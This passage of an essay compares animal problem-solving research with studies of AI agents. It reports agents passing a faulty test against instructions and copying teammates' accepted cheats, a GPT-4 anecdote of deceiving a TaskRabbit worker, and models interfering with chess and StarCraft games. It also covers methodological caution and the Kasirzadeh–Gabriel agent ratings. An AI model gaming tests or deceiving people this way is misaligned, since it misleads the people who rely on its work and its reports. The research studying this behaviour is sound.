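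These scores should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to generate the descriptions and problems at scale, and only one answer to each problem counts as correct. They tried to exclude problems with a better solution, but a model could still lose marks for choosing a different part that would have worked. In the main test, the model also can't pick anything up and try it, whereas Veronika the cow could feel what each end of her brush did.

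The problems therefore test whether a model can think of a new means, but not whether it would find one by acting. In Goodhart Labs' chess test, an agent had to look around the computer before it could use the engine. That makes the test more like leaving a stick in an animal's cage, even though the designers knew the engine was there.

### Copying a teammate's shortcut

An agent that uses a surprising method may also have got it from another agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code would fail that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

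Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted. Of the agents that saw a cheat listed as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations. One is that the agent gets its method from the record. It might then appear to have worked out a way round the faulty test when it had only followed an example, much as Chica first stacked two boxes after watching Grande try. The other is that acceptance acts as permission to use a method the agent could have found anyway.

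There is evidence that examples of cheating influence agents both by supplying a method and by implying permission. Showing agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, which suggests that the method itself helped. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record listed as rejected, which permission can't easily explain. But when Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Those 30 found a way to cheat with no example to copy, and few agents did so without being told what would be accepted.

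The 94 per cent figure means that we can't tell from a cheating agent's final code whether it reasoned its way to the idea. Every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code, so original details aren't enough to show that the idea was original. The figure doesn't mean that nearly all the agents had to learn the method from a teammate.

The effect of an example also depended on what the agent could still read. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. This drop from 70 per cent is easier to explain if the agents were responding to the text in front of them than if they had a lasting goal of cheating.

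Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an example of a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It saw the same kind of example as the other models and could have submitted the same kind of code, so the range of available actions doesn't explain why it behaved differently.

### Washoe's water bird

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own with earlier attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs in a few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have combined the two signs to describe something new, or she may have produced an apt pair by chance, as a chimpanzee that makes many signs sometimes will.

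The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. The earlier researchers had noted the most impressive moments without asking what else could explain them or counting the other moments.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on AI. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 got past a test meant to keep out computer programs by hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind. They point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. They recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurs and in what circumstances, compare it with a control condition, and say what would count as evidence for their theory. They don't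 deny that AI systems could come to pursue harmful goals in secret.

The same caution applies to headlines such as Lane's *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (2026). The model, GPT-6 Astra, tried to gain an advantage by taking a bot that a person had made. One such incident shows that a model can do something, but not how readily it does it or what goal it has.

Palisade's experiment is better evidence than an anecdote because it reports rates for several models. But the hint that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed resembles the help Nim got from his trainers. It may have shown them that the usual means would fail, or suggested what the experimenters hoped to see.

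Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one scenario, but a weaker reason to deny that the model has a goal during the scenario, since a goal given by a prompt can organise behaviour for as long as the prompt is there.

The same standard applies to animals. The evidence from Mango and Veronika is convincing mainly because the experimenters recorded repeated trials and varied the conditions.

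### Rating goals and reach separately

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a way to describe such agents without treating everything that makes them powerful as one property. They rate each system from 0 to 5 on four scales. Three of these are relevant here:

- **Goal complexity** runs from having no goal, through pursuing a single goal directly, to balancing many subgoals and setting new goals without limit.
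- **Generality** is the range of tasks that the system can do well, from a single game to everything a human mind can do.
- **Efficacy** combines how much the system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. The same degree of control counts for least in a simulation, for more if people have to carry out what the system suggests, and for most in the physical world.

The fourth scale, autonomy, measures how far a system can act without supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems as follows:

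| | Goal complexity | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The car can do fewer kinds of tasks than ChatGPT-3.5 but has far more effect on the world. Neither generality nor efficacy is quite the same as breadth, because a system might bring about only a few very important outcomes.

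Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo the lowest rating above zero for both generality and efficacy, but they still credit it with a single goal that takes a complex series of actions to achieve. They don't count a system as an agent if it can only observe. That minimum is a very weak version of the scope view, and a thermostat would meet it.

They also point out that the same model can have very different ratings depending on its tools and surroundings. Connecting a language model to a computer immediately raises its efficacy. It can also raise goal complexity, because an agent that can look things up and carry out longer plans can handle more complicated goals. But this rating describes how complicated a goal the agent can manage, so it could rise even if the user keeps asking for the same result.

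Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider a goal more complex if it has constraints, such as achieving one thing without letting another happen. By that standard, winning at chess without outside help is a more complex goal than simply winning. When o3 interfered with the game, it had far more ways to act than a chess engine, but it may have been pursuing a simpler goal than the intended one. The ten Astra agents that lost after the appeal to honesty could have used the opponent's engine, and they may have been pursuing the more complex goal.
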